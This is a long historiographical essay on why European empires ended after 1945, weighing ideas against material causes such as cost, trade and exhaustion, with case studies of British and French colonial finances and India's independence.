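# Ideas and material causes in explanations of the end of empire

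## What ended, when, and the rival explanations

Decolonization is the end of formal colonial rule, usually through the creation of an independent state. The word most often refers to the thirty years after the Second World War, when the overseas empires of Britain, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Portugal broke up. Empire here means one state's rule over other peoples who lack equal political standing within it, and the metropole is the ruling country. In 1938 about 644 million people lived in colonies, protectorates and other dependencies, according to the survey chapter *Decolonization as Moment and Process*. That figure excludes the dominions (Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa), which by then governed themselves. The United Nations gives a figure of 750 million for 1945, almost a third of the world's population. Fewer than 2 million people now live in the seventeen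 territories it still lists as non-self-governing.

Historians agree on most of the dates but disagree about the causes. Some credit nationalism and a growing belief that colonial rule was wrong, while others credit debt, military weakness and the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Many credit all of these without saying how much each mattered.

### From 1939 to 1975

In 1939 Britain had by far the largest empire, including India, Burma, Malaya, much of Africa and many Caribbean islands. France ruled Indochina and large parts of North and West Africa. The Dutch held the East Indies, today's Indonesia, and Belgium held the Congo. Portugal, whose empire was the oldest, held Angola, Mozambique and some smaller territories. Italy had Libya and had recently conquered Ethiopia. Spain kept only remnants, and Germany had lost all its colonies in the First World War. Among the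 non-European powers, Japan ruled Korea and Taiwan, and the United States ruled the Philippines.

Counting colonies is hard because the total depends on how a colony is defined. Becker (2019), in *Introducing COLDAT*, merged four earlier datasets and defined a colony as a territory outside Europe whose affairs a European state dominated and whose people the colonizer cast as inferior. Our World in Data's *Number of European overseas colonies* (2023) uses his dates to count the colonies in each year, and Voronoi's *The Number of European Colonies by Country (1450-2000)* presents the figures.

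| Colonizer | 1939 | 1950 | 1960 | 1961 | 1970 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 53 | 47 | 44 | 41 | 20 | 13 |
| France | 26 | 24 | 18 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Portugal | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Belgium | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Italy | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spain | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 94 | 84 | 75 | 57 | 31 | 15 |

These figures count present-day countries, so British India appears as several colonies, and a country that two powers shared may be counted twice. Where Becker's sources disagree about when a colony ended, Our World in Data uses the latest date. That is presumably why the Dutch still have two colonies in 1961, more than a decade after they gave up most of Indonesia. *Decolonization as Moment and Process*, which counts colonies on a different basis, gives 163 in 1913, 68 in 1965 and 33 in 1995.

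Independence came in bursts, the first in Asia between 1945 and 1949. Japan had overrun almost all the European colonies in Southeast Asia in the winter of 1941–42, and when it surrendered, nationalists in Indonesia and Vietnam declared independence before the Europeans could return in strength. Britain left India and Pakistan in 1947, and Burma and Ceylon in 1948. The Dutch tried to retake Indonesia by force but began to withdraw at the end of 1949. France fought on in Indochina until its defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954.

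Africa followed about a decade later. In 1945 its only formally independent states were Egypt, Ethiopia and Liberia, excluding white-ruled South Africa. By 1960 there were 27, according to Klose's *Decolonization and Revolution*. Seventeen African colonies became independent in that year alone, fourteen of them French, which explains the sudden drop in the French row of the table. Algeria did not become independent until 1962, after an eight-year war. Most of Britain's colonies in East and Central Africa became independent between 1961 and 1964.

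Portugal kept its empire longest. After a military coup in Lisbon in April 1974, it recognized Guinea-Bissau's independence that September, and Mozambique, Cape Verde, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Angola became independent during 1975. By then only a few large colonies remained, such as Rhodesia and South West Africa (now Zimbabwe and Namibia).

The United Nations counts more than 80 former colonies that have become independent since 1945. Its membership rose from 51 in 1945 to 144 in 1975, but that rise overstates the number of new countries, because old ones such as Sweden, Spain and Japan also joined. The number that joined in 1960 is slightly uncertain, because *Decolonization as Moment and Process* gives eighteen new members, while the United Nations membership list has seventeen, of which sixteen are African and the other is Cyprus.

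### Four ways to leave a cricket field

Hyam (2007), in *Britain's Declining Empire*, sorted the explanations of Britain's retreat by the ways a batsman might leave the field in cricket. A batsman is bowled out when the ball gets past his bat and hits the wicket behind him. In this explanation, nationalists and freedom fighters defeated Britain directly. A batsman is run out when he tries to score by running between the two wickets and a fielder breaks the wicket with the ball before he reaches safety. On this view, Britain overreached because its commitments outgrew its economy. A batsman retires hurt when he leaves injured rather than beaten, and the injury in Hyam's scheme is a collapse of morale, a "failure of will". In the last explanation, the crowd boos the batsman off the field. The crowd is foreign opinion, which was loudest at the United Nations.

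Surveys of the subject have to cover more than Britain, and they usually sort explanations by where the causes lay. Klose distinguishes metropolitan theories, about developments in the ruling country, from peripheral ones, about independence movements in the colonies, and international ones, about relations between states. Other historians use different names for the same three categories. This paragraph uses metropolitan, colonial and international. "Bowled out" is the colonial explanation and "booed off" is an international one. "Run out" and "retired hurt" are both metropolitan, although overstretch also has an international side, since the growth of a country's rivals may make its commitments too much for it.

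Britain loses in all four images, but some historians think it chose to stop. Darwin's *The End of the British Empire* examines, among other theories, the idea that the British decided they no longer needed an empire and would do better in the rich man's club of Europe. The cricket equivalent is a declaration, when a captain ends his own side's batting because he thinks it has enough runs. Two of the five explanatory models in *Decolonization as Moment and Process* fit that description. In one, colonial rulers carry out a long-planned transfer of power to colonies they have prepared for it. In the other, they give up formal rule because business can extract the same profits more cheaply without it. The image of booing also covers only one international pressure, disapproval of colonialism. In the chapter's "world politics" model, the rivalry between two superpowers left no room for old empires,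 which could have been true even if nobody had disapproved of colonialism.

Of his four explanations, Hyam settled on international pressure and gave little credit to colonial nationalism, as the imperial historian Porter reports in *Trying to Make Decolonisation Look Good*. Hyam wanted to explain how British governments came to be "prepared to open the door to whoever knocked". Porter replies that perhaps they always had been. In his account, the empire had run for a century on few staff, a second-rate army and the cooperation of local people, so a serious Western challenge and a general withdrawal of that cooperation were enough to bring it down. This gives colonized people a part in ending the empire, though more by withdrawing their help than by rebelling.

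The British literature tends to give colonial causes the least weight. *Unfinished Decolonisation and Globalisation* (Hack, 2019) traces the three-part scheme through the work of Jack Gallagher and John Darwin, two leading historians of the British Empire. Gallagher wanted domestic, international and colonial causes studied together, but Hack finds that in practice he credited nationalists with little more than a final push against British control that was already failing. This may partly reflect the historians' sources, since a scholar who works mainly from the files of British officials will learn most about what worried those officials.

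### Ideas and material causes

The three levels classify causes by where they lay, but causes can also be classified as ideational or material. An ideational cause is a belief, value, norm or argument that changes what people want or what they think they may do. (A norm is a shared standard of acceptable conduct for a given kind of actor, such as a state.) A material cause is a change in money, force, labour or strategic position that alters what people can do or what they must give up to do it. This division does not match the three levels, so nationalism and the United Nations cannot be paired only with ideas, or the metropole only with money.

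Ideas can be found in any of the three places. In the colonies they include the conviction that a people is a nation and ought to govern itself. Klose recounts how delegates to the Fifth Pan-African Congress, held in Manchester in October 1945, used the Allies' wartime promises of self-determination to demand an immediate end to colonial rule. Internationally, the view spread that no state may rule another people, and the United Nations General Assembly wrote it into a declaration in 1960. In the metropole, the historian and politician Thomas Macaulay had said in the 1830s that if Indians absorbed British notions of liberty and took their country back, it would be "the proudest day in English history". Porter thinks that this tradition was genuine, if sometimes thin, but also that it later helped politicians present a retreat as a plan. A minister's use of an idea in a speech is therefore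 weak evidence that it motivated him.

Material causes are just as widely spread. A dock strike in a colony, a budget deficit in the metropole and a threat from Washington to stop a loan all change the cost of keeping a colony.

Metropolitan politics is the hardest part to classify as material or ideational. Suppose a government gives up a colony because voters will not tolerate a long war there. The soldiers and the money are material, but what voters will tolerate depends partly on whether they think the war is just, and casualties they accept in one decade may cause a scandal in another. "Failure of will" covers both a public that is tired of paying and a public that has come to feel ashamed. Material causes and ideas are also mixed in what *Decolonization as Moment and Process* calls the unburdening model, in which rulers gave up colonies whose burdens had come to outweigh their benefits.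 The burdens it lists include military and fiscal ones as well as damage to the colonizer's reputation, which can suffer only if other people hold a norm against what the colonizer is doing.

One way to sort such cases is to ask whether the burden would have remained if beliefs had been different but the money and troops had been the same. By this test, reputation is ideational. The test helps less where one kind of cause produced the other. In 1949 the United States threatened to cut off the Dutch from Marshall Plan aid, its programme for rebuilding Europe, if they did not leave Indonesia. The threat was a material cause for the Dutch, but the Americans may have made it out of anticolonial conviction or strategic calculation. Military events could also change beliefs. On Klose's account, Japan's capture of Singapore in 1942 did lasting damage to European prestige, that is, to what people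 in the colonies believed about their rulers.

### Three questions

Historians of decolonization do not always make clear what they are trying to explain, as *Decolonization as Moment and Process* points out. At least three questions get confused with one another: why colonial rule ended at all, why it ended when it did, and why nation-states replaced it.

The chapter dismisses the first as naive, presumably because every empire ends sooner or later. That seems too quick, because an empire can end without colonial rule ending. Germany had twelve colonies in 1914 and none by 1923, but the victors took them over under League of Nations mandates, and the total number of colonies across the European powers in Voronoi's figures fell only from 101 to 97. So we still need to explain why most of the territories that Europeans gave up after 1945 did not pass to a new imperial ruler. The chapter itself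 notes that in earlier collapses everyone had taken such a succession for granted.

A belief that people had held for forty years cannot alone explain why most of Africa was independent by the mid-1960s rather than in the 1990s. Something must have changed shortly before. In 1943 the British minister Herbert Morrison compared self-government for some colonies to giving a child of ten a latch-key, a bank account and a shotgun, and after 1945 almost all colonial experts still expected colonial rule in Africa to last. In Hack's summary, Darwin points to the run of British disasters between 1938 and 1942, which turned Britain from the world's great creditor into a debtor and drew in the Americans and Soviets. Hack objects that the war may have been only the final catalyst, acting on a will and a capacity for self-government that had been growing in Asia for years.

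The third question is easy to miss because the nation-state now looks like the natural outcome, though the planners did not see it that way. Britain promoted federations in Malaya, the Caribbean, Central Africa and South Arabia, and most of them broke up. The empire might also have become a single political community in which Africans and Asians voted on the same terms as Europeans. Britain's Nationality Act of 1948 gave people from Commonwealth countries generous rights to settle in Britain and become citizens, but those who stayed in the colonies gained no representation in Parliament.

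A cause can be decisive for one of these questions and irrelevant to another. Debt and military strain may explain why Britain wanted to leave the Caribbean around 1960, but not why Jamaica and Trinidad became separate states in 1962, when the federation Britain had sponsored collapsed. A norm of national self-determination might determine what a colony became, while the date depended on budgets and wars.

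### When several causes are each enough

Even when the question is agreed, a "decisive" cause can mean either a necessary one, without which the outcome would not have happened, or a sufficient one, which is enough to bring it about by itself. American military victory in 1945 was sufficient, or nearly so, to end Japan's empire, where no liberation movement had yet been able to challenge Japanese rule.

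The causes are harder to separate in Indonesia, where the Dutch faced both an armed independence movement they had failed to crush and the American threat to their aid. If either alone would have driven them out within a few years, then each was sufficient and neither was necessary, which is called overdetermination. But if the Dutch could have paid for the war as long as the aid continued, and could have managed without the aid had there been no war, then each cause was necessary and neither was sufficient. The events of 1949 are consistent with both accounts. The accounts differ in their counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if one of the causes had been absent.

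Klose writes that decolonization was caused by the interplay of metropolitan, peripheral and international forces, and few would disagree. But either account of Indonesia is consistent with this claim, so it doesn't show how much each force mattered. Whether independence was overdetermined also depends on which of the three questions one asks. If the guerrilla war would have worn the Dutch down by 1953 anyway, the American threat was necessary for independence in 1949 but not for eventual independence.

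## What colonies cost and returned

The simplest material explanation of decolonization is that Europeans left because their colonies were no longer profitable. Hyam's "run out" and the unburdening model are both versions of it. If this explanation is right, colonies must have come to cost their rulers more than they returned before the struggle over independence began, and the ministers who made the decisions must have known and cared.

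### Counting the cost

In 1986, Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback published the best-known accounting of the British Empire's costs and returns. They estimated how much capital British investors put into the empire before 1914, what it earned, and how much British taxpayers spent on defending it. According to *Colonialism on the Cheap* (Cogneau, Dupraz and colleagues, 2024), they found that the average taxpayer paid heavily for imperial defence while the gentry and some London businessmen took the gains. Patrick O'Brien reached much the same conclusion in 1988. Paul Kennedy and Avner Offer replied that these studies overstated the military cost. That cost is hard to measure partly because a navy does several jobs at once. A cruiser that guarded the route to India could also guard food imports from Argentina, and if Britain would have built it anyway, it is not a cost of ruling India.

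Both studies stop in 1914, so they do not show what the empire cost when Britain was giving it up. Kennedy accepted that the cost argument might be stronger for the 1930s, and stronger still for the 1950s. But if Davis and Huttenback were right, the empire was already costing most British taxpayers more than it returned to them in 1900, and it lasted another half-century. An empire can survive at a loss to the nation as a whole if the people who gain from it have more political influence than the people who pay for it.

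In *The political economy of imperial trade policies*, Bonfatti, Facchini and colleagues (2026) collected the tariff rules of seven imperial powers and 127 colonies between 1815 and 1960. In their model, preferential tariffs within an empire raise the profits of the firms that trade there. As the vote spreads to poorer people, the typical voter owns a smaller share of those firms and has less reason to support the preferences. In the data, preferences did become less likely as the imperial power extended the vote. The finding concerns tariffs rather than independence, but it shows how an empire could stop being profitable for the people who decided its policy even if the country's total return stayed the same.

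Jacques Marseille's *Empire colonial et capitalisme français* (1984), subtitled "the story of a divorce", was long the standard account for France. Marseille noticed that French colonies, taken together, bought more from abroad than they sold, year after year. Because international payments have to balance, he inferred that money from the French state and French investors had covered the gap. On this reading, the empire was a growing financial burden and slowed the modernization of French industry by tying up capital that would have earned more at home.

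Cogneau and colleagues examined colonial budgets, ministry accounts and loan records for 1833 to 1962, covering colonies that held 94 per cent of the empire's population in 1937. French public spending on these colonies came to 1.3 per cent of France's gross domestic product (GDP) over the whole period, and 82 per cent of it was military. Development aid came to 0.2 per cent. The trade deficits that Marseille had found were real, but local spending by the French armed forces mainly covered them, above all during the wars in Indochina and Algeria. A more recent French text, *Le coût de l'empire colonial français* (2026), calls the statistical basis of the older account very fragile. Cogneau's own book, *Un empire bon marché* ("an empire on the cheap"), takes the same view, after what the Paris School of Economics describes as fifteen years of research.

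The average obscures a sharp rise in cost after the Second World War. The empire cost France 0.4 per cent of GDP in 1833–1869, 0.5 per cent in 1870–1919 and 0.6 per cent in 1920–1939. It then cost 3.2 per cent in 1946–1962, mostly because of the two wars against independence. This later expense may explain why France gave up, but it cannot explain why the fight over independence began, because it came largely from that fight.

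The totals are not exact, because Cogneau and colleagues had to rely on secondary sources and approximations for the two wars and have no military figures for the Second World War. They probably overstate the empire's cost by counting colonial soldiers in the French army as a colonial expense, including those who fought for France in Europe during the First World War, without counting their service as a return. Even so, their estimate of the cost before 1940 is small.

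The cost was smaller still in French West Africa, a federation of what are now eight countries. *The Black Man's Burden* (Huillery 2014) found that the federation took 0.29 per cent of French public spending, and so an even smaller share of GDP. Only 0.05 percentage points of that went on the region's development, and the rest paid for the military and central administration. French taxpayers supplied about 2 per cent of the federation's revenue. African taxpayers supplied much of the rest, and a disproportionate share of local spending went on the salaries of French officials.

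One of the eight countries became independent in 1958 and the other seven in 1960, two years before Algeria. If expense had decided the matter, France would presumably have given up Algeria first and kept West Africa. A fair objection is that Huillery's figure is an average over more than a century, while a minister in 1956 would have worried about the next ten years. French grants to the colonies had risen after 1946, when Paris set up an investment fund for them known as FIDES.

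### Macmillan's profit and loss account

Harold Macmillan moved from the Treasury to become British prime minister in January 1957, after the Suez invasion failed. He soon asked for "something like a profit and loss account" for each colony, to weigh against the political and strategic arguments for keeping it. He also asked which colonies would be ready for independence in the next few years, and which would demand it too insistently for Britain to refuse.

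Finlayson (2002), in *The Cabinet Committee System and the Development of British Colonial Policy, 1951-1964*, traces the request through the Cabinet papers. The Colonial Office wrote three memoranda. One was a reference document on the individual territories, and another summarized it and set out Britain's responsibilities to them. The third covered the colonies' balance of payments, their sterling assets, the aid they received and the special position of Hong Kong. A committee of officials under the Cabinet Secretary, Norman Brook, decided to send ministers all three as background to a general paper of its own. Finlayson reads this as officials taking the chance to promote their own views.

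It would have been hard to work out whether Britain made or lost money on its colonies. When a member of Parliament asked in November 1957 what they cost, the minister replied that net spending from British government funds in 1956–57 had been £47.3 million (Hansard, 1957), roughly 0.2 per cent of Britain's GDP at the time. He added that the cost of administration "cannot be isolated". The question was about aid, so the figure presumably left out the garrisons. In 1956 ministers were told to expect £51 million of military spending in eastern Asia alone, against £9.5 million of non-military spending there. But it isn't obvious how much of the £51 million to count as a cost of the colonies. Officials valued the naval base at Singapore partly because it gave Britain some influence over American policy towards China, a benefit that couldn't be measured in money.

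The officials concluded that the economic considerations "tend to be evenly matched" and were unlikely to decide whether a territory should become independent. They thought leaving too early could do damage, but holding on for selfish reasons after a colony was ready would do far more, because Britain would lose the goodwill that a negotiated independence brought. Brook's general paper was more cautious, advising Britain to keep its authority in each territory until the people generally wanted a transfer of power and could sustain a state. It warned against launching "immature, unstable and impoverished units". It predicted that Nigeria, two federations and perhaps Singapore would become independent within ten years. It put fourteen other territories, including Kenya, Uganda and Tanganyika, in a slower category that would advance in internal self-government, though it warned that Uganda might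 ask for more. Ten of the fourteen were independent by early 1967.

So the audit gave Macmillan no economic reason to hurry, and for a while he did not. *The Conservative Government and the End of Empire, 1957-1964* (Hyam and Louis, 2000) describes the officials' response as a rebuff that delayed any faster transfer of power for two years, except in Cyprus. After Macmillan won the election of October 1959, the empire "unravelled instantly and without remission". The colonies' costs and returns are unlikely to have changed as much between 1957 and 1960 as British policy did.

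Historians can use the episode as evidence for either material causes or ideas. Macmillan's question suggests that cost was on his mind, and Hyam and Louis quote another historian who wondered whether he would have asked it if he had come from the Foreign Office instead. Perhaps he had already made up his mind and wanted figures to support him. The answer did not support him, but he went ahead anyway. Finlayson concludes that the many policy studies of these years had little effect on what Britain did, and that decolonization was not a planned process.

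Ministers could know about the strain without acting on it. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, R. A. Butler, told the Cabinet in 1952 that Britain had to reduce its overseas commitments to fit its economy, and the Defence Committee was still hearing much the same in 1961. Ministers would also spend more on a colony when they had a strategic reason. In January 1958 they backed a larger development programme for the Aden Protectorate to protect the neighbouring base, although a Treasury minister warned that the programme was unlikely to bring an economic return.

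### Cartier and the Dutch example

In France, the argument for leaving the colonies because of their cost came from the journalist Raymond Cartier, who toured French Africa for the weekly *Paris Match* in 1956 and asked whether France was wasting its money there. He pointed to the Netherlands, which had lost Indonesia in the worst possible way and within a few years was more prosperous than before. He suggested that the Dutch might not have prospered if they had been building railways in Java instead of draining land and modernizing factories at home. Cartier did not particularly object to colonial rule itself. Cogneau and colleagues place his followers, the *cartiéristes*, among conservatives who had at first supported the empire.

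The French government did not take the advice at first. In 1958 it launched the Constantine plan, a large public investment programme in Algeria, and it went on fighting there until 1962. Charles de Gaulle came closer to Cartier's view than anyone else in power when he told a press conference in April 1961 that Algeria cost France more than it brought in, and that decolonization was in France's interest and was therefore its policy. By then the war had lasted more than six years, France's colonies in West and Equatorial Africa were already independent, and French voters had approved self-determination for Algeria in a referendum. De Gaulle may have believed what he said, but he was also defending a retreat to people who hated it, and it was easier to justify by national interest than by defeat.

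France does not seem to have followed Cartier's policy afterwards either, since it kept sending aid to its former colonies in Africa and he kept complaining about it. The aid he objected to also cost far less than the wars.

### Models in which values stay the same

Economists have looked for slower changes that might have made empire unprofitable even if opinions of it had stayed the same. In a theory Erik Gartzke and Dominic Rohner published in 2011, a lead in technology first allows some states to conquer others cheaply. The lead shrinks as military technology spreads, and economic growth raises wages, which makes soldiers and occupation more expensive. Growth also shifts wealth from land and minerals, which an army can seize, toward skills and complex production, which an occupier cannot simply take. A rich country then does better to buy the raw materials it needs than to hold the land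 they come from.

Some British officials reasoned similarly. In a July 1956 report described by Finlayson, they asked whether Britain might now secure its oil better through the friendship of the producing countries than through force, but they ruled out any cut in British forces in the Persian Gulf. The theory fits the fact that Portugal, the poorest of the main colonial powers, stayed longest. But wages and industrial structure change over generations, so it better explains why rich states lost interest in conquest than why so many colonies became independent in a single year.

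Bonfatti (2012), in *Trade and the Pattern of European Imperialism, 1492-2000*, models trade between two industrial countries, which can stand for Britain and France, and one possible colony. Each of the three has one unit of raw materials. Britain also has *b* units of manufactures and France has *f*, both between 1 and 2, and the colony has none. Everyone values the two goods equally. Under free trade, the price of manufactures, measured in raw materials, is then 3/(*b* + *f*), and each industrial country's imports of raw materials are half of (price × its manufactures − 1).

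Suppose that *b* and *f* are both 2. The price is three quarters, each country imports a quarter of a unit of raw materials, and the two share the colony's trade equally. If *f* is 1 instead, the price is 1, Britain imports half a unit, and France imports nothing. A country that annexes the colony controls the colony's trade policy, so it can shut out its rival and cannot be shut out itself. Evenly matched rivals both have a lot to gain from this, so they fight over colonies. Bonfatti finds this pattern before 1770 and again between 1880 and 1938. A country that is far ahead already has the trade and gains little from annexation, which is how he explains Britain's restraint in the mid-nineteenth century.

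Empire ends when the manufactures of industrial countries differ enough that neither of two rivals gains by annexing a colony. French and British cars differ, for example, and some people in each country want the other's. Industrial countries then trade more with one another, and the colony matters less as a market. Shutting out a rival also starts to hurt the empire's own consumers, who lose goods they want.

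Bonfatti's evidence is mainly historical. The area under colonial rule since 1492 rises and falls roughly when the model implies it should. He acknowledges that Algeria and the Portuguese colonies are exceptions, which is awkward for the model because they include some of the places where Europeans fought hardest to stay.

In *Rise and Fall of Empires in the Industrial Era*, Bonfatti and Coşar (2024) offer a theory of how large an empire should be. In their theory, an empire lowers the cost of trade between an industrial country and agricultural ones through common laws, currency and language. The ruling country adds territories until the gain from one more just covers the cost of governing and holding it. It can also tax them, up to the point at which they would revolt. While few countries have industry, trade between a colony and its ruler is a large share of trade for both. As industry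 spreads, colonies can buy from many suppliers and industrial countries sell more to each other, so trade within empires becomes a smaller share of world trade and the optimal size of an empire falls.

An obvious objection is that most African colonies never accounted for much of their rulers' trade. Bonfatti and Coşar answer that a small gain was enough, because these colonies were cheap to take and run. According to Huillery's figures, which they cite, even the conquest of West Africa in the 1890s took only about half a per cent of French public spending.

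Their statistics support the account of how empires rose better than the account of how they fell. Among thirteen empires, those with more industry per head in 1913 had grown more since 1830 (a correlation of 0.59). British records also show that trade in similar manufactures between countries was already growing before the twentieth century. This supports the mechanism but makes it a weaker explanation of the timing, because European empires kept growing for decades after the trend began. Giving up an old colony is also a different decision from not taking a new one. By 1950 Britain and France had long since paid for the conquest and built the offices. If keeping a colony cost less than taking it, a moderate fall in its value would not be a reason to leave.

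Bonfatti's earlier model, in *Decolonization* (2008), centres on the colony's choice of whether to rebel. The colonizer takes part of the colony's wealth and threatens to stop trading with it if it rebels. The threat is weaker when the colony can sell its goods to a third country, so a change in world markets can make revolt attractive without any change in what the colonized people believe. But the model assumes that independence would bring the colony a gain that no bargain with the colonizer could provide. Bonfatti therefore assumes a wish for self-rule and holds it constant while he varies the trade.

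### Dollars and the sterling area

Some colonies became more valuable to Britain after 1945, which is hard to explain if falling returns ended the empire. Britain had large wartime debts in pounds and was short of the dollars it needed to buy American food and machinery. Nearly all the colonies and many other countries belonged to the sterling area, whose members kept their reserves in London in pounds and pooled the dollars they earned. When an American tyre company bought Malayan rubber, the dollars went into the pool and Malaya received a credit in pounds. Britain could spend the dollars at once, but import controls limited how quickly Malaya could spend its credit on American goods, so in effect Malaya was lending to Britain. Malaya earned more dollars than any other colony, mainly from rubber and tin, and the Gold Coast was also an important earner through its cocoa exports.

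The Gold Coast (as Ghana) and Malaya both became independent in 1957, while the Gambia, which had little to offer the Treasury, remained a colony until 1965. A government that kept colonies for their returns would have held on to the first two and let the poor ones go.

Defenders of the cost account can fairly reply that Britain did not need to rule Malaya to benefit from its dollars. Malaya and Ghana both stayed in the sterling area after independence. The relevant return is what Britain gained from ruling a country beyond what it would have gained from trading with it. *The Economic Case Against Colonialism*, published by the IEA, a free-market think tank, makes a similar point about the whole empire. It puts colonial trade at between 7 and 15 per cent of British GDP at its peak and argues that much of this trade might have taken place without British rule. The dollar pool also became less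 important, because the dollar shortage was easing by the late 1950s and Britain let foreigners convert their pounds freely into dollars from the end of 1958.

But this answer depends on the new governments being friendly. In a Commons debate of April 1958, one speaker compared Britain to a bank whose foreign deposits had grown while its reserves had fallen (Hansard, 1958). Some of those deposits belonged to colonies and former colonies, and a hostile government could have tried to withdraw them. This helps explain why the officials who answered Macmillan gave so much weight to goodwill. Their calculation was economic, but it depended partly on what Ghanaians and Malayans would think of Britain after independence.

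### Where the costs came from

Costs raise the same difficulty, because what a colony costs depends on what its people demand and what its rulers think they have to provide. From 1900 French law required the colonies to fund themselves, and for decades they largely did. After 1945 France spent public money on roads, ports and clinics in Africa, and African workers claimed the same pay and benefits as Europeans. Both changes required people to come to believe that Africans were entitled to these things, or that denying them these things had become dangerous, and neither belief followed from the price of exports such as groundnuts.

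The spending may still have had material motives. FIDES could have been a way to raise exports, or to calm unrest before it grew. Both material conditions and ideas also affected the cost of the war in Algeria, the largest item. That cost depended on the Algerian nationalists' weapons and numbers, but also on how much they were prepared to suffer for independence and how long French governments went on believing that Algeria was part of France. The accounts record what was spent but not why. A French government that had felt free to run Senegal in 1955 as it had in 1925 would have spent much less, for example, but the accounts cannot show whether conscience or fear of revolt prevented it.

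## Government records on the Second World War and India

Ministers and officials wrote down their reasons, which budgets don't record, in letters, telegrams and cabinet minutes. The papers on India are unusually easy to consult because the British government published twelve volumes of them as *The Transfer of Power 1942–7*. India was by far the most populous European colony, and its independence in August 1947 is the usual test of the view that the Second World War ended the British Empire by exhausting Britain.

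### The argument from exhaustion

In the winter of 1941–42 Japanese forces took Malaya and Singapore and advanced through Burma towards India. Rangoon fell on 8 March 1942. Three days later Winston Churchill told the Commons that he was sending a minister, Stafford Cripps, to India with an offer. Under the offer, Indians could write their own constitution after the war and leave the Commonwealth if they wished. In the 1947 debate recorded in Hansard's *India Government Policy*, Churchill connected the offer with the Japanese advance, which had left India without an assured defence.

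Under a 1939 agreement, Britain paid for much of India's war effort, including most of the cost of Indian troops abroad. It paid with credits in pounds, known as sterling balances, which India, like Malaya, could not spend freely. India had been in debt to Britain before the war, but by the end of it Britain owed India about £1.3 billion, out of total sterling balances of roughly £3.5 billion. To pay for imports, Britain then borrowed $3.75 billion from the United States, and Congress approved the loan in July 1946. In return, Britain promised that within a year it would let foreigners change pounds earned through trade into dollars.

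Britain was also running out of soldiers and officials. Its armed forces shrank from about five million in 1945 to fewer than one and a half million by the end of 1946. In the same 1947 debate, Cripps said that the officers of the senior civil and police services through which Britain controlled India were about half European and half Indian. Britain had stopped recruiting Europeans to these services during the war, he said, and by 1945 emergency regulations were keeping many officers in posts they were due to leave. Meanwhile, Indians were rapidly replacing British officers in the Indian Army.

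*Decline and Fall*, the New York Sun's review of Peter Clarke's history of these years, quotes him calling the British "as much victims as victors". In Clarke's account, they were victims of their American allies.

Britain's debt to India is a weaker reason for leaving than it looks, since leaving did nothing to reduce it. While Britain governed India, it could control how fast India drew on its balances, which would be harder after independence. The debt did remove an older reason for staying, which was to make sure that India paid what it owed Britain. The dollar crisis came too late to explain the decision. Britain announced in February 1947 that it was leaving India, but it didn't make the pound convertible until July and had to suspend convertibility in August. Ministers may have foreseen the crisis, but the shortage of soldiers and officials bears more directly on whether Britain could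 govern.

### India from 1942 to 1947

The Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, rejected Cripps's offer, largely because it gave Indians too little power during the war. In August 1942 Congress and its most famous leader, Mohandas Gandhi, launched the Quit India movement to demand that the British leave at once. The government arrested the leaders, and crowds attacked railways, telegraph lines and police stations. The viceroy (the king's representative in India), Lord Linlithgow, told Churchill that the unrest was the most serious rebellion since 1857.

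The government crushed the Quit India revolt of August 1942 within weeks in most places. The National Archives' *Indian independence, part one* reproduces an army telegram of 17 August reporting that people were beginning to realize that "troops mean business" and that flights over disturbed areas were having a good effect. Britain could still hold India by force at one of the worst moments of the war, though many of the soldiers and most of the police it used were Indian.

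Their loyalty became less certain after the war. Subhas Chandra Bose, a former Congress president, had led the Indian National Army (INA), which fought beside the Japanese and drew many of its men from Indian prisoners of war. In November 1943 the commander-in-chief, Claude Auchinleck, reported that Bose's provisional government had aroused "practically no interest in India". In the same telegram he asked for help in keeping Bose out of Chinese broadcasts, the BBC and news agency reports, so Indians may have shown little interest partly because they had heard little about it.

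Interest grew quickly in November 1945, when the army tried three INA officers, a Hindu, a Muslim and a Sikh, in Delhi for waging war against the king. Their counsel, Bhulabhai Desai, spoke for ten hours. According to DailyO, he argued that the case concerned the right of the INA rather than the conduct of three individuals. People protested across India. The court sentenced the men to transportation for life, but Auchinleck released them, telling his senior officers that enforcing the sentences would probably have caused a mutiny.

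A naval mutiny began on 18 February 1946, when sailors at a signals school in Bombay went on strike over their food and their commander's insults. The strike spread to as many as 20,000 men and dozens of ships before Indian political leaders persuaded them to surrender. *Labour's First Year*, a review of an early book on Clement Attlee's government, credits this mutiny and unrest in the air force with finally convincing ministers that they had to act. That is doubtful for the naval mutiny, because the cabinet had already decided in January to send three ministers to negotiate in India. Attlee announced the mission the day after the mutiny began.

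The mission proposed a loose federation, but Congress and the Muslim League, which wanted a separate Muslim state, could not agree on it. Lord Wavell, who had succeeded Linlithgow as viceroy, already had a plan for such a failure. Chawla writes in *Wavell's Breakdown Plan, 1945-47* that it would have handed over four Hindu-majority provinces first and ended British rule everywhere by March 1948. On 6 June 1946 the cabinet refused to set a date and decided that Britain must "maintain our responsibilities" until the Indian leaders agreed.

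By Wavell's count, religious riots in Calcutta in August 1946 killed 4,400 people and left more than 100,000 homeless. On 20 February 1947 Attlee announced that Britain would leave by June 1948 even if the parties had not agreed. This deadline was only three months later than the one in Wavell's plan, which the government had rejected. Attlee also replaced Wavell with Lord Mountbatten, who brought the date forward to August 1947.

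### Money, collaborators, promises and Congress

The letters ministers exchanged that winter contain little evidence that bankruptcy was the immediate reason for leaving India. The Indian magazine Frontline quotes a letter that Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, wrote to Attlee on 1 January 1947. Bevin argued against leaving quickly, even though he complained that he could offer foreign countries "neither credit, nor coal, nor goods". He accused his colleagues of trying to "scuttle" out of India "without dignity or plan", and he seems to have thought that a poor country could not risk looking weak as well.

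Attlee replied to Bevin the next day, writing mainly about the people Britain relied on to govern India. "We have always governed India through the Indians," he wrote. A district of one or two million people often had only one or two white officials, and the Indians who did the rest of the work now expected to serve an Indian government. Britain could not rely on the Indian Army and did not have enough troops of its own to impose its rule. Attlee was describing the loss of what historians call collaborators, the local soldiers, officials, chiefs and elites through whom a colonial state governed.

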